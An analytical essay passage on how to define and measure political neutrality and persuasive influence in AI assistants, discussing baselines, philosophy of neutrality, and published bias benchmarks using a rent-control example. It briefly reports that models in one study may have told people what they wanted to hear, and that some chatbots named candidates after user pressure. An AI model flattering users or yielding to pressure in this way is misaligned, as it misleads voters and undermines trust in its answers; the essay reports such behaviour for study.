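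The main result is that, across the proposals, average opinion tended to change in the same direction after the AI conversations as in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26, respectively).

Those p-values show that the association is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they don't measure how closely the AI's influence resembled deliberation. A weak association would also have been harder to detect in the control group, which had about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 among those who discussed the policies. This makes the contrast between the two groups less decisive, and a direct test of the difference would be more convincing.

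The changes an AI causes can also be perfectly associated with those deliberation causes even when the AI raises support too much for every proposal. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points, and an AI changes it by +0.5, +1 and +1.5. The association is perfect because the gap is always one point, but the AI has moved support for the first proposal in the wrong direction and left all three too high. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one question at a time, which would catch this error.

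The AI conversations differed from the deliberative polls in one respect, leaving the gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged (+0.03 points) where the polls had narrowed it. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, by about 0.1 points, but the difference from the control group was not significant. Perhaps information moves the average opinion and talking with opponents brings the parties together, which would partly answer the question about briefing and discussion. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. A ten-minute chat is also much shorter than a deliberative poll, and the two studies took place years apart with different people.

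The benchmark replaces the usual zero with a standard that already includes a change of opinion. In the rent-control example, voters stayed at 50 with no answer and moved to 64 after the plea. Suppose a deliberative poll would move the same voters to 58, and a balanced AI answer moves them to 55.

| What the voter receives | Average rating afterwards | Distance from silence | Distance from deliberation |
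|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 50 | 0 | −8 |
| Balanced AI answer | 55 | +5 | −3 |
| Deliberative poll | 58 | +8 | 0 |
| Plea for the measure | 64 | +14 | +6 |

If deliberation is the standard, the balanced answer moved people too little, and silence does worse than the plea. DeliberationBench compares patterns across many proposals rather than subtracting one rating from another, but it rests on the same assumption that an AI should change people's opinions where deliberation would.

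It also still needs an ordinary zero point. The researchers measure the AI's effect against people's earlier ratings and the travel chat, and the effect of deliberation against opinions before the event. They use the polls only to judge whether the change was good. This separates measuring how much influence there was from deciding how much of it was legitimate, whereas the neutral answer was supposed to serve both purposes.

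The separation has clear advantages. An AI isn't penalized for teaching people something. People who disagree about rent control need to agree only that a deliberative poll is a fair way to find out which way voters should move. Participants in such a poll also come closer than most voters to having both arguments in mind.

But someone also has to choose which sides the briefing materials include, how much space each side gets and which experts answer questions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make these choices from "a 'view from nowhere'". If a briefing overstated how much rent control reduces construction, an AI that repeated the mistake would match the poll, and one that corrected it might look biased. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls because an AI may sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

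The standard is also expensive and goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the most recent poll. The city in the rent-control example would need to recruit a random sample of voters, agree on a briefing and hold the discussions before the referendum. It would have to repeat this for the next measure, and voters would already be asking the assistant about both measures in the meantime.

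## Can neutrality be defined without a baseline already chosen?

If neither facts nor equal space reliably leaves voters where they were, an auditor could instead define neutrality by an answer's effect. Under this definition, called neutrality of effect, a neutral answer on rent control would help neither tenants nor landlords. But helping someone means leaving them better off than they would otherwise have been, so the definition already includes a comparison with some starting point.

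### The circle

Call the starting point b, and let Y again be a voter's support for the measure. An answer a then helps the tenants by

H(a) = E[Y | a] − E[Y | b]

The measure either passes or fails, so whatever helps the tenants hurts the landlords by the same amount. An answer can therefore help both campaigns equally only if H(a) = 0, meaning it leaves voters, on average, where b would have left them.

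To use this neutral answer as her zero point, a0, the auditor first has to say what b is. If b is a0 itself, every answer counts as neutral, even the plea for rent control, because each answer is compared only with itself. If b is something else, such as silence, she already chose her zero point when she chose b. Measuring from the neutral answer then gives the same average figures as measuring from b, so the neutral answer adds nothing.

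In the invented figures, the factual summary brings voters to 56. The same text helps the tenants by six points compared with silence (50), hinders them by two compared with a deliberative poll (58), and is neutral if voters would otherwise have used a search engine that also took them to 56.

### When doing nothing is neutral

The philosopher Joseph Raz addressed this problem for states in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, defends a strong version of his argument. For Raz, people are neutral in the primary sense if they can affect the parties' fortunes, help or hinder the parties equally, and do so because they see a reason to affect them equally. Someone who affects the parties equally for other reasons, or by accident, has only what Raz calls by-product neutrality. An auditor who measures only opinions can't tell primary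 neutrality from by-product neutrality.

Raz also distinguishes two forms of state neutrality. The narrower form requires the state to give people equal chances of living by the ideals they already hold, and the wider form also requires it not to make them more likely to adopt one ideal than another. The philosopher Wojciech Sadurski thinks the wider form is impossible and that liberals don't need it. But the wider form is the relevant one for persuasive influence. An assistant that told both campaigns' supporters how to vote by post would treat their existing views equally, but the auditor wants to know whose views it changed.

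Raz's main example is a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no commercial or other relations with either country. Suppose it could have supplied both with a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay wasn't neutral unless it started supplying the country that lacked it. But as neutrality is commonly understood, a country stops being neutral if it starts sending one side militarily useful goods after the fighting has begun.

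These verdicts conflict because one uses the help Uruguay could have given as its baseline, and the other uses the trade Uruguay already had. *The Morality of Freedom* argues more generally, in a passage Iwasa quotes, that "there are always different base lines leading to conflicting judgments", with no rational grounds for preferring any of them. Iwasa infers that nobody can know which action is neutral.

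The example alone doesn't establish that much, since two baselines can conflict even if there is a good reason to prefer one. Sadurski offers one. Both countries went to war with rational expectations about their resources, including which foreign suppliers they could count on. Uruguay took nothing from Somalia that Somalia had reason to expect, so it didn't hinder Somalia. Iwasa replies that rational people can expect different things in the same circumstances, depending on their assumptions.

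Expectations also depend on past behaviour, which is a particular problem for assistants. If an assistant has always declined to compare candidates, another refusal disappoints nobody. Once it has compared them on request, a refusal looks more like cutting off an established supply. If an assistant had favoured the tenants in every past referendum, both campaigns would reasonably expect it to do so again. By Sadurski's test, an even-handed answer would then count as hindering the tenants.

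Raz takes another example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, who defines neutrality as giving the parties equal help or hindrance. Two children in a dispute each ask their father for support. If he refuses, the older and stronger child will win, and Montefiore says the result would be the same if he helped both equally. The father is neutral either way, though the weaker child may find this neutrality odd. Raz concludes that neutrality differs from fairness and that acting neutrally can be unfair.

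Whether equal help changes the balance between two sides depends on how one measures it. Suppose landlords have handed out 10,000 leaflets and tenants 4,000, and an assistant then delivers each side's case 5,000 times. The landlords' lead is still 6,000, but their share of all the messages has fallen from about 71 percent to 62.5 percent. An auditor who measures the lead would find the assistant neutral, while one who measures the share would find that it helped the tenants. So an auditor has to choose a measure as well as a starting point.

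### Taking things as they are

A common way to avoid choosing a baseline is to treat the status quo as neutral. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised American courts for this in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy". The title refers to *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Over the next three decades the Court also struck down minimum-wage laws and other measures to protect workers.

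According to Sunstein, the judges saw the common law rules of property and contract as part of nature, so they thought that leaving wages to the market was doing nothing and that setting a minimum wage was taking sides. But market wages also depended on rules that courts had made and enforced. The legal scholar David Bernstein tested Sunstein's account against the historical record in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. Historians may disagree about what the judges believed, but the point about baselines doesn't depend on who is right.

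*The Partial Constitution* (Sunstein, 1993) argues that constitutional law still treats the status quo as neutral and any departure from it as partisan. A post on the legal blog Balkinization (2022) asks what baseline Justice Brett Kavanaugh was using when he argued that the US Constitution is neutral on abortion, so the political process should decide it. Someone who starts from the right to abortion that Americans had until 2022 sees the Court taking something away, while someone who starts from the Constitution's text, which doesn't mention abortion, may see the Court returning the question to voters.

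The same thing happens in descriptions of rent control. In a city without a cap, an assistant might write that the measure "would restrict what owners can charge". In a city that has had a cap for forty years, the assistant might describe a proposal to end it as "removing a protection for tenants". Both descriptions are accurate, and both treat the current law as the starting point. Even a bare figure can have this effect. Fisher and colleagues point out that if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an AI that replies with the current share, 30 percent, may appear to endorse it.

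Voters' present opinions are part of the status quo too. Suppose a misleading answer raised a city's support for rent control from 40 to 50 last year. An auditor who starts from 50 records ten points of influence against rent control if the assistant corrects the mistake and voters return to 40, but none if the assistant leaves the mistake alone.

There are good practical reasons to use the status quo as a baseline anyway. An auditor can observe it, whereas she can only guess at what voters would think in a fairer or better-informed city. Tenants and landlords have also made plans around the current law. But these reasons would be just as good if the status quo were heavily biased towards one side.

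### Does a neutral aim avoid the problem?

Rawls wrote that political neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. Fisher and colleagues apply this definition to AI developers. This definition needs no baseline, because whether someone meant to favour a side doesn't depend on what the audience would otherwise have believed.

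A neutral aim is also achievable. Patten notes in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) that almost every policy affects different ways of life unequally. For instance, when the law protects basic liberties, boring and unpopular ways of life lose followers whom a stricter society would have stopped from leaving. Liberals don't think they owe those ways of life any compensation. Similarly, a company can promise not to favour the landlords, but it can't promise that its answers will never benefit them.

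The weakness is that an act can favour one side even when its aim is neutral. In Patten's example, legislators make the majority's religion the official one only to increase citizens' respect for the state, with no view on whether the religion is true. The policy still favours one religion over others. Similarly, a company might train its assistant to agree with the majority of a city's voters in order to keep subscribers. If that majority favours rent control, the training benefits tenants, even though the company wasn't trying to help them.

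A neutral aim doesn't determine a zero point either. Two writers with equally neutral aims could produce the summary that leaves voters at 56 and the one that leaves them at 61. Knowing that both meant well would help us decide whether to blame them, but not which summary should count as zero influence.

### Does equal treatment avoid it?

Patten locates neutrality of treatment between a state's intentions and the effects of its policy. It requires the policy itself to be equally accommodating to rival ways of life. Patten's definition of neutrality of effects, by contrast, mentions "an appropriate baseline".

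For equal treatment to be a separate idea from equal results, there must be a way to measure what the state gives each group that doesn't depend on the results. Patten describes a philanthropist who could give two worthy projects equal sums or give each the amount that would make them equally successful. In another case, a town lets any group book a field for the team sport of its choice. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never raise a team. The town has still treated them equally, because it gave both groups the same permission.

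The best way to avoid a circular definition of neutrality is to compare how two sides are treated. If a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 percent and those used in another at 25 percent, the treatment is unequal whatever the starting point, because the comparison is between the two rates. An auditor can likewise compare what an assistant gives tenants with what it gives landlords, without estimating what voters would otherwise have thought.

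Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people equally, and each has a rough counterpart in an assistant:

| Strategy | What the state does | What an assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Privatization | Sets general rules and leaves people to pursue their own aims | Follow the same rule for every request, whichever side it comes from |
| Generic entanglement | Provides things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service | Give polling hours and the text of the measure |
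| Evenhandedness | Gives comparable but different support to each group | Help a tenant and a landlord each write a letter to the council |

Polling hours seem neutral because voters on both sides need them. Arguments about rent control are harder to compare because they have no obvious unit. A philanthropist can count money, but a word count misses how good the arguments are. If the auditor measures an argument's strength by how many readers it convinces, she is measuring effects again and needs a baseline. She could instead ask logicians and housing experts to grade the arguments, which would keep treatment separate from effect but rely on their judgement.

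Equal treatment also doesn't determine how large the effect is. The town's policy helped the softball players a great deal and the cricketers hardly at all, and Patten accepts this because the aim is to give everyone a fair opportunity, whatever the outcome. Using an equally treated pair of arguments as the zero point therefore means choosing a standard of fairness. The standard may be a good one, but meeting it doesn't show that the arguments left voters unmoved.

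### Which impossibility arguments matter here?

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible. Their arguments concern AI systems in general, and some only slightly weaken the case for using a neutral answer purely as a reference.

Patten argues convincingly that people can be neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States, for example, might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has also stayed out. Patten is replying to the argument that even a neutral system takes a position, because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. An auditor may likewise choose a reference text because she values tolerance and still use the same text for everyone she tests.

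Another argument is that the centre is a political position like any other. Iwasa illustrates this with numbers. If two people want −4 and 6 units of some good, the state can supply 1, which is five units from each. If a third person wants exactly 1, supplying that amount favours her, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying 1,000 units, which nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999. These are nearly equal in proportion, but they differ by up to ten units, compared with five when the state supplies 1, so whether this is more neutral depends on the measure.

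The argument rules out treating a moderate opinion, such as support for a looser cap, as free of any viewpoint. It has less force against a factual answer, which needn't recommend a position between the two sides. An auditor can still use a moderate answer as the baseline, as long as she doesn't claim that the answer has no effect.

The argument that inaction favours the stronger side matters more, because silence is the obvious fallback for someone who gives up on the neutral answer. Iwasa extends it to the minimal state, arguing that it favours libertarians over everyone else. But "favours" needs a baseline too. The father's refusal to step in favours the older child compared with evening up the contest, but changes nothing compared with his being out of the house. So the argument doesn't prove that inaction is always partial, though an auditor who uses silence as the baseline still has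 to defend that choice.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully know an action's consequences or a decision-maker's intentions. Uncertainty about consequences would be a serious obstacle if the auditor had to predict rents in ten years, but for the formula she needs only the average change in a group of voters, which a randomised experiment can estimate with a known margin of error. The circularity argument is stronger, because even if she knew every consequence of every answer, she would still have to decide which answer to use as the baseline.

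Doubt about intentions matters only if the zero point is defined as what a well-meaning speaker would say. The formula has no term for intention, so an auditor can use a fixed text as the zero point without knowing why someone wrote it.

Their technical arguments are that models learn from biased human data and that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply. An auditor can avoid both problems by having people write the reference text. Both problems return if she instead uses the model's own usual answer, which varies from one reply to the next. She could then measure from an average, as with the coin toss between AB and BA, but no single reply would be the zero point.

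### Can an answer be roughly neutral?

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, and quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa reports that Raz denied that a state could even approximate neutrality between different ideas of the good life. These may be claims about different things. A country can be more or less neutral in a war, depending on how much help it sends to one side, even if no state could be roughly neutral between all the ways its citizens might live.

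For a zero point, the difficulty is that "closer to neutral" still means closer to some point. The factual summary leaves voters at 56 and the plea leaves them at 64, and which of them is more neutral depends on where that point lies:

| Neutral point | Summary's distance from it | Plea's distance from it | Closer to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (silence) | 6 | 14 | Summary |
| 58 (deliberative poll) | 2 | 6 | Summary |
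| 61 (the other factual summary) | 5 | 3 | Plea |

The order reverses at 60, halfway between the two ratings. People who disagree about the neutral point can therefore still agree that the summary is closer to it, provided they all put it below 60. That agreement may be enough for a developer choosing between two drafts, but it doesn't settle how much influence the plea had, for which the table gives three values, 14, 6 and 3.

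### A zero by convention

A bolder reply is that the zero point can be a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale, if differences from it mean something. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 wherever the zero is, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But calling 20 degrees twice as hot as 10 depends on the choice of zero, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

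The same is true of influence. The plea leaves voters eight points higher than the summary wherever the zero is. If the zero is silence, the plea has more than twice the summary's influence (14 points against 6). If the zero is the deliberative poll, the plea moves voters up by six points and the summary moves them down by two.

An auditor could publish one reference text and use it to compare two companies' assistants, or the same assistant before and after an update. People would only have to agree to keep using the same text and to assign similar readers to each answer at random, even if they disagreed about whether the text was neutral.

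Comparisons between different groups of readers are less safe, because the summary used as the zero point can itself affect some groups more than others. In a second city, for example, the newspapers might have already printed everything in the summary. Voters there stay at 50 after reading it, and the plea takes them to 60. Measured from the summary, the plea has more influence in the second city than in the first (ten points against eight), although voters there moved less in total (ten points against fourteen).

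Comparing differences also requires a constant unit, which setting the zero by convention doesn't provide. Shifts from 48 to 54 and from 88 to 94 are both six points, but the first could change someone's vote and the second probably won't.

An auditor can't use a conventional zero to determine whether an answer influenced anyone, or which side it helped. A company could truthfully report that its assistant has zero influence relative to the published text, and most people would take this to mean the assistant changes nobody's mind.

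If the zero is only a convention, the reference text doesn't need to be neutral, and the plea would work just as well for comparing answers. The choice of reference matters when someone uses the zero to set a limit. A five-point limit allows average ratings from 45 to 55 if the reference is silence and from 59 to 69 if it is the plea. These ranges don't overlap, so whoever sets the limit needs a reason other than convention for choosing the reference.

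## What do current tests of political neutrality measure?

The tests of AI political neutrality that companies, academics and a newspaper have published since 2025 measure quite different things. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares the help a model gives to opposite sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) checks single answers for five kinds of bias. In June 2026 the Washington Post counted which side's arguments chatbots presented. Other researchers used readers' judgments. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people which party an answer favoured. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a score called OvertonScore to measure how much of the range of accepted opinion an answer covered. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked people on both sides of an issue whether they approved of an answer.

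| Test | Material scored | Scorer | Meaning of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Two answers to opposite requests | An AI model | Both sides get equally good help |
| Five kinds of bias | A single answer | An AI model | The answer has none of five faults |
| Washington Post test | The arguments in a short answer | The newspaper | Both sides' arguments appear |
| Perceived slant | A single answer | Readers | Readers don't think it favours a party |
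| OvertonScore | The views in an answer | Readers | Every view within the accepted range appears |
| Maximum equal approval | A single answer | Readers on each side | Both sides approve equally, as much as they jointly can |

No row mentions what readers believe about the issue after reading.

### Equal help for both sides

Paired prompts are requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as persuasive essays for and against rent control. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for stories, jokes and reviews of the evidence, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers. The two answers are even-handed if they are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would get a low score if the essay for rent control had three detailed paragraphs and the essay against it was a few bullet points.

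In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) covers newer models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 95, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*.

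A model could score 100 percent for even-handedness and still be very persuasive. Suppose the tenants' essay moves its readers from 50 to 64, and the landlords' essay moves its readers from 50 to 36. The model has helped both sides equally, but each essay has moved its readers by fourteen points. The same test also measures whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a sentence that begins "although". Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 35 percent of its answers. That isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the prompts asked for one side's case, but it shows that we can learn little about either answer in a pair from how even-handed the pair is.

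The comparison between companies is also rough. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell Claude to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results, but they can't fully explain the ranking, because Gemini came first without them.

As graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and their disagreements arose partly from how they defined even-handedness. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

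Whoever designs the test also chooses how closely the two answers must match to pass. If both had to use words like "although" in the same place, almost every model would fail, but if they only had to be equally long, a grader would miss loaded language. Anthropic describes its standard as a compromise between these extremes. A score of 95 percent therefore shows how often a model met a standard that the company thought both meaningful and achievable.

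### A zero for bias

OpenAI's test has an explicit zero. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, rates each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) after checking it for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

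The roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each with five questions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to this test and adds no new score.

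To develop the grading rules, OpenAI also prepared reference answers that illustrate the objectivity it wants. OpenAI says that even these answers don't score zero under its strict rules. It presumably means that they don't average zero, since The Decoder describes a balanced reply to a question about "endless wars" that scored 0.00, against 0.67 for one that agreed with the user's complaint. A score of zero means that a particular grader can find no faults in an answer. Such an answer could still change a reader's mind about military spending.

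OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses about recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. The test also excludes web search, so it doesn't measure any slant that comes from the choice of sources, which could matter for questions about current candidates.

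### Is a refusal neutral?

OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, whereas Fisher and colleagues include refusal among their eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system, and one to all the AI systems that people use. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over the information they get.

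| Technique | What it could mean for rent control | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss the measure | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives the date of the vote instead of the arguments | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | Safety, fairness |
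| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone nearly the same answer, whatever it knows about them | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Tenants and landlords each get a model that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The company discloses which way its model leans | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

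Many of these techniques don't produce an answer that could serve as a zero point. A label shows the voter which way an answer leans but doesn't remove the lean. A diverse market may be healthy, but it offers many answers without establishing any of them as the reference. Refusal does provide a reference, but that reference is again silence, with the same problems.

Uniform neutrality looks more promising because an auditor can check it by posing as different users and asking the same question. POLI-SHIFT, for example, included users who stated their politics. But the formal definition requires only that the answer stay nearly the same when information about the user changes. An assistant that sent every voter in the city the same plea for rent control would satisfy it. Under reflective neutrality, the answer changes with the user. A tenant would get arguments she already likes, and a test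 that averaged over tenants and landlords might find no lean.

Fisher and colleagues also examined which of the four single-answer techniques current models use. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) reports that, among ten models, the open-source ones showed more political bias and engaged more readily with harmful content. These results help compare developers, but a model that refuses to answer and one that presents six viewpoints can both pass as approximately neutral, even though they are unlikely to influence a voter in the same way.

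### How the question changes the verdict

The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them* reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and both sides' arguments in 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43.3 percent. The newspaper had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level, which left little room to present both sides.

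A critic reran the test and at first got similar results, with 38 percent for Claude. He then removed the instructions. Finally, he kept only the questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, where few Republicans supported the supposed right-wing answer.

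| Conditions | Left-only answers, GPT-5.5 | Left-only answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, with only the questions that divide the parties | 15.8% | 0% |

The first three rows show that the format matters a lot. The last row is weaker evidence about the models, because dropping questions changes the test without changing the models' answers. But it does show that a neutrality score depends on which issues someone counts as live controversies.

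Even on that list, the Post's measure misses answers that mention both sides but still favor one. When the critic had newer AI models rescore the answers for this, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's favored the left at least somewhat. The Post's measure had counted only about a sixth of GPT-5.5's answers as one-sided.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) offers a general explanation for conflicting verdicts. Many studies that find a left-leaning bias use forced-choice questions, such as whether the government should regulate corporations more, so the model must agree or disagree and can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. Tam instead gave two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 84 unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The version that had only learned to predict text often argued for a position,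 sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions and human preferences gave a balanced list of perspectives on the political topics.

Tam concludes that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the format. This is plausible, but she compares her own results with those from other researchers' tests, often of other models. The rerun of the Post's test is better evidence because it varied the instructions for the same model.

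Tam's study also includes a third measure, based on a direction she had previously found in the model's internal activity. This direction separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats, with the boundary near zero. The further-trained model averaged 0.169 over the 84 sentences, which is on the Republican side and about twice as far from zero as the average Republican tweet (0.080), although the text it produced took no side. Tam doesn't know why. The result is a reason for caution about inferring a political lean from which side of zero a score falls on. Stray and colleagues similarly point out that nobody has shown the middle score on political quizzes to be neutral.

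Open-ended and forced-choice questions each measure how a model treats one kind of request, so open-ended questions shouldn't be taken as the only ones that reveal what it is really like. A voter who wants an overview of rent control asks an open-ended question, while one who has ten minutes to complete her ballot may ask for a yes or no. Several chatbots gave NPR's reporters names after a little pressure. Tam adds that further training left the partisan structure inside the model intact, so inferring and amplifying a user's party identity could bring partisan text back. Anthropic's test uses one answer to one short prompt, so it would probably miss a shift that took several turns to develop.

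### Asking the readers

An AI grader applies a company's definition of bias. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instead asked people whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models answer more neutrally, and more users trusted those answers.

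A perfect score here would mean that readers see no slant, and a refusal could achieve it. Readers may also see slant in a balanced answer, because people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as hostile to their own side (the hostile media effect).

OvertonScore is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. It measures what proportion of the perspectives in that window an answer includes. If there were five such perspectives on rent control and an answer included three, it would score 0.6. A refusal would score very badly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the measure in a study with 1,208 participants. Stray and colleagues object that adding a perspective always improves the score, even if the addition makes the answer too long to read or loses the approval of another group.

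### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues propose a definition meant to capture this trade-off. For an answer y to a given question, let s₁(y) be its approval among people on one side and s₂(y) its approval among people on the other. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer could win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

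y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y on the Pareto frontier

"Arg min" means the answer for which the quantity is smallest. Some invented scores for rent control show why the definition needs both parts.

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea for the measure | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

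The refusal has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer the two paragraphs. The plea is on the frontier, but its gap is large. The two paragraphs are therefore the neutral answer among these three.

In theory, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. If two points on that line were both on the frontier, the higher one would have more approval from both sides, so the lower one could not be on the frontier after all. The argument assumes that small changes to a text change approval smoothly, and that for each side there is some answer it likes better than the other side does. Both assumptions seem reasonable.

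This makes the level of approval unique, but different texts can reach that level. Two summaries of the measure could each score 0.68 with both sides, while one leaves voters at 56 and the other at 61. Stray and colleagues expect an essentially unlimited number of small variations on any answer. An auditor who wanted a zero point would still have to choose among the texts with equal approval.

The test of the definition used 20 value-based American controversies, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers, with ten real questions from Reddit on each, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each gave a default answer to every question. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement,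 bringing the total to 1,600 answers.

Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", giving 208,152 ratings in all. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), where 0.75 means "agree".

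| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it came closest to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
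| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced answer did well, but it could have done badly if one side had trusted AI less or thought the model had chosen weak arguments for its position. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about abortion can agree to some extent about how an AI should discuss it. Equal averages alone aren't enough, however. Grok's default answer had almost the same average with both sides, but it leaned left on some issues and right on others, and it was on the frontier for only 5 percent of them.

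An average score of 0.68 lies between indifference and plain agreement. "Closest to the definition" also means closest among the eight kinds of answer compared, and both sides might prefer another kind.

People approved of a balanced answer less than one that took their side, but the average drop was less than 10 percent. On abortion, though, approval fell by 26 percent among conservatives, and on moving police funds to social services it fell by 14 percent among liberals. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all, such as the participant who wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

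Participants rated answers on their own side about as fair as balanced ones, with scores differing by at most 2 percent on average. This is a concern for anyone who wants readers to certify neutrality. The definition addresses it by also requiring approval from opponents, who gave one-sided answers scores below 0.50.

Giving the two sides equal weight is disputable. If 90 percent of a city supports rent control, each opponent's approval counts nine times as much as each supporter's. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal parties alike preserves the stronger party's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight often helps minorities, that favouring one side would drive the other to a different source, and that people disagree about which side is more powerful. They want neutrality so that both sides can trust the same source of information, which is a good reason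 to seek both sides' approval but has little to do with whether the source changes people's opinions.

### Approved and persuasive

Stray and colleagues openly accept this. They repeat Stray's earlier objection to an AI that never changes anyone's mind. They want the AI to present each side's strongest case, and they rely on the other side's disapproval to keep out manipulation. They leave future experiments to test whether this works and whether it also favours true claims.

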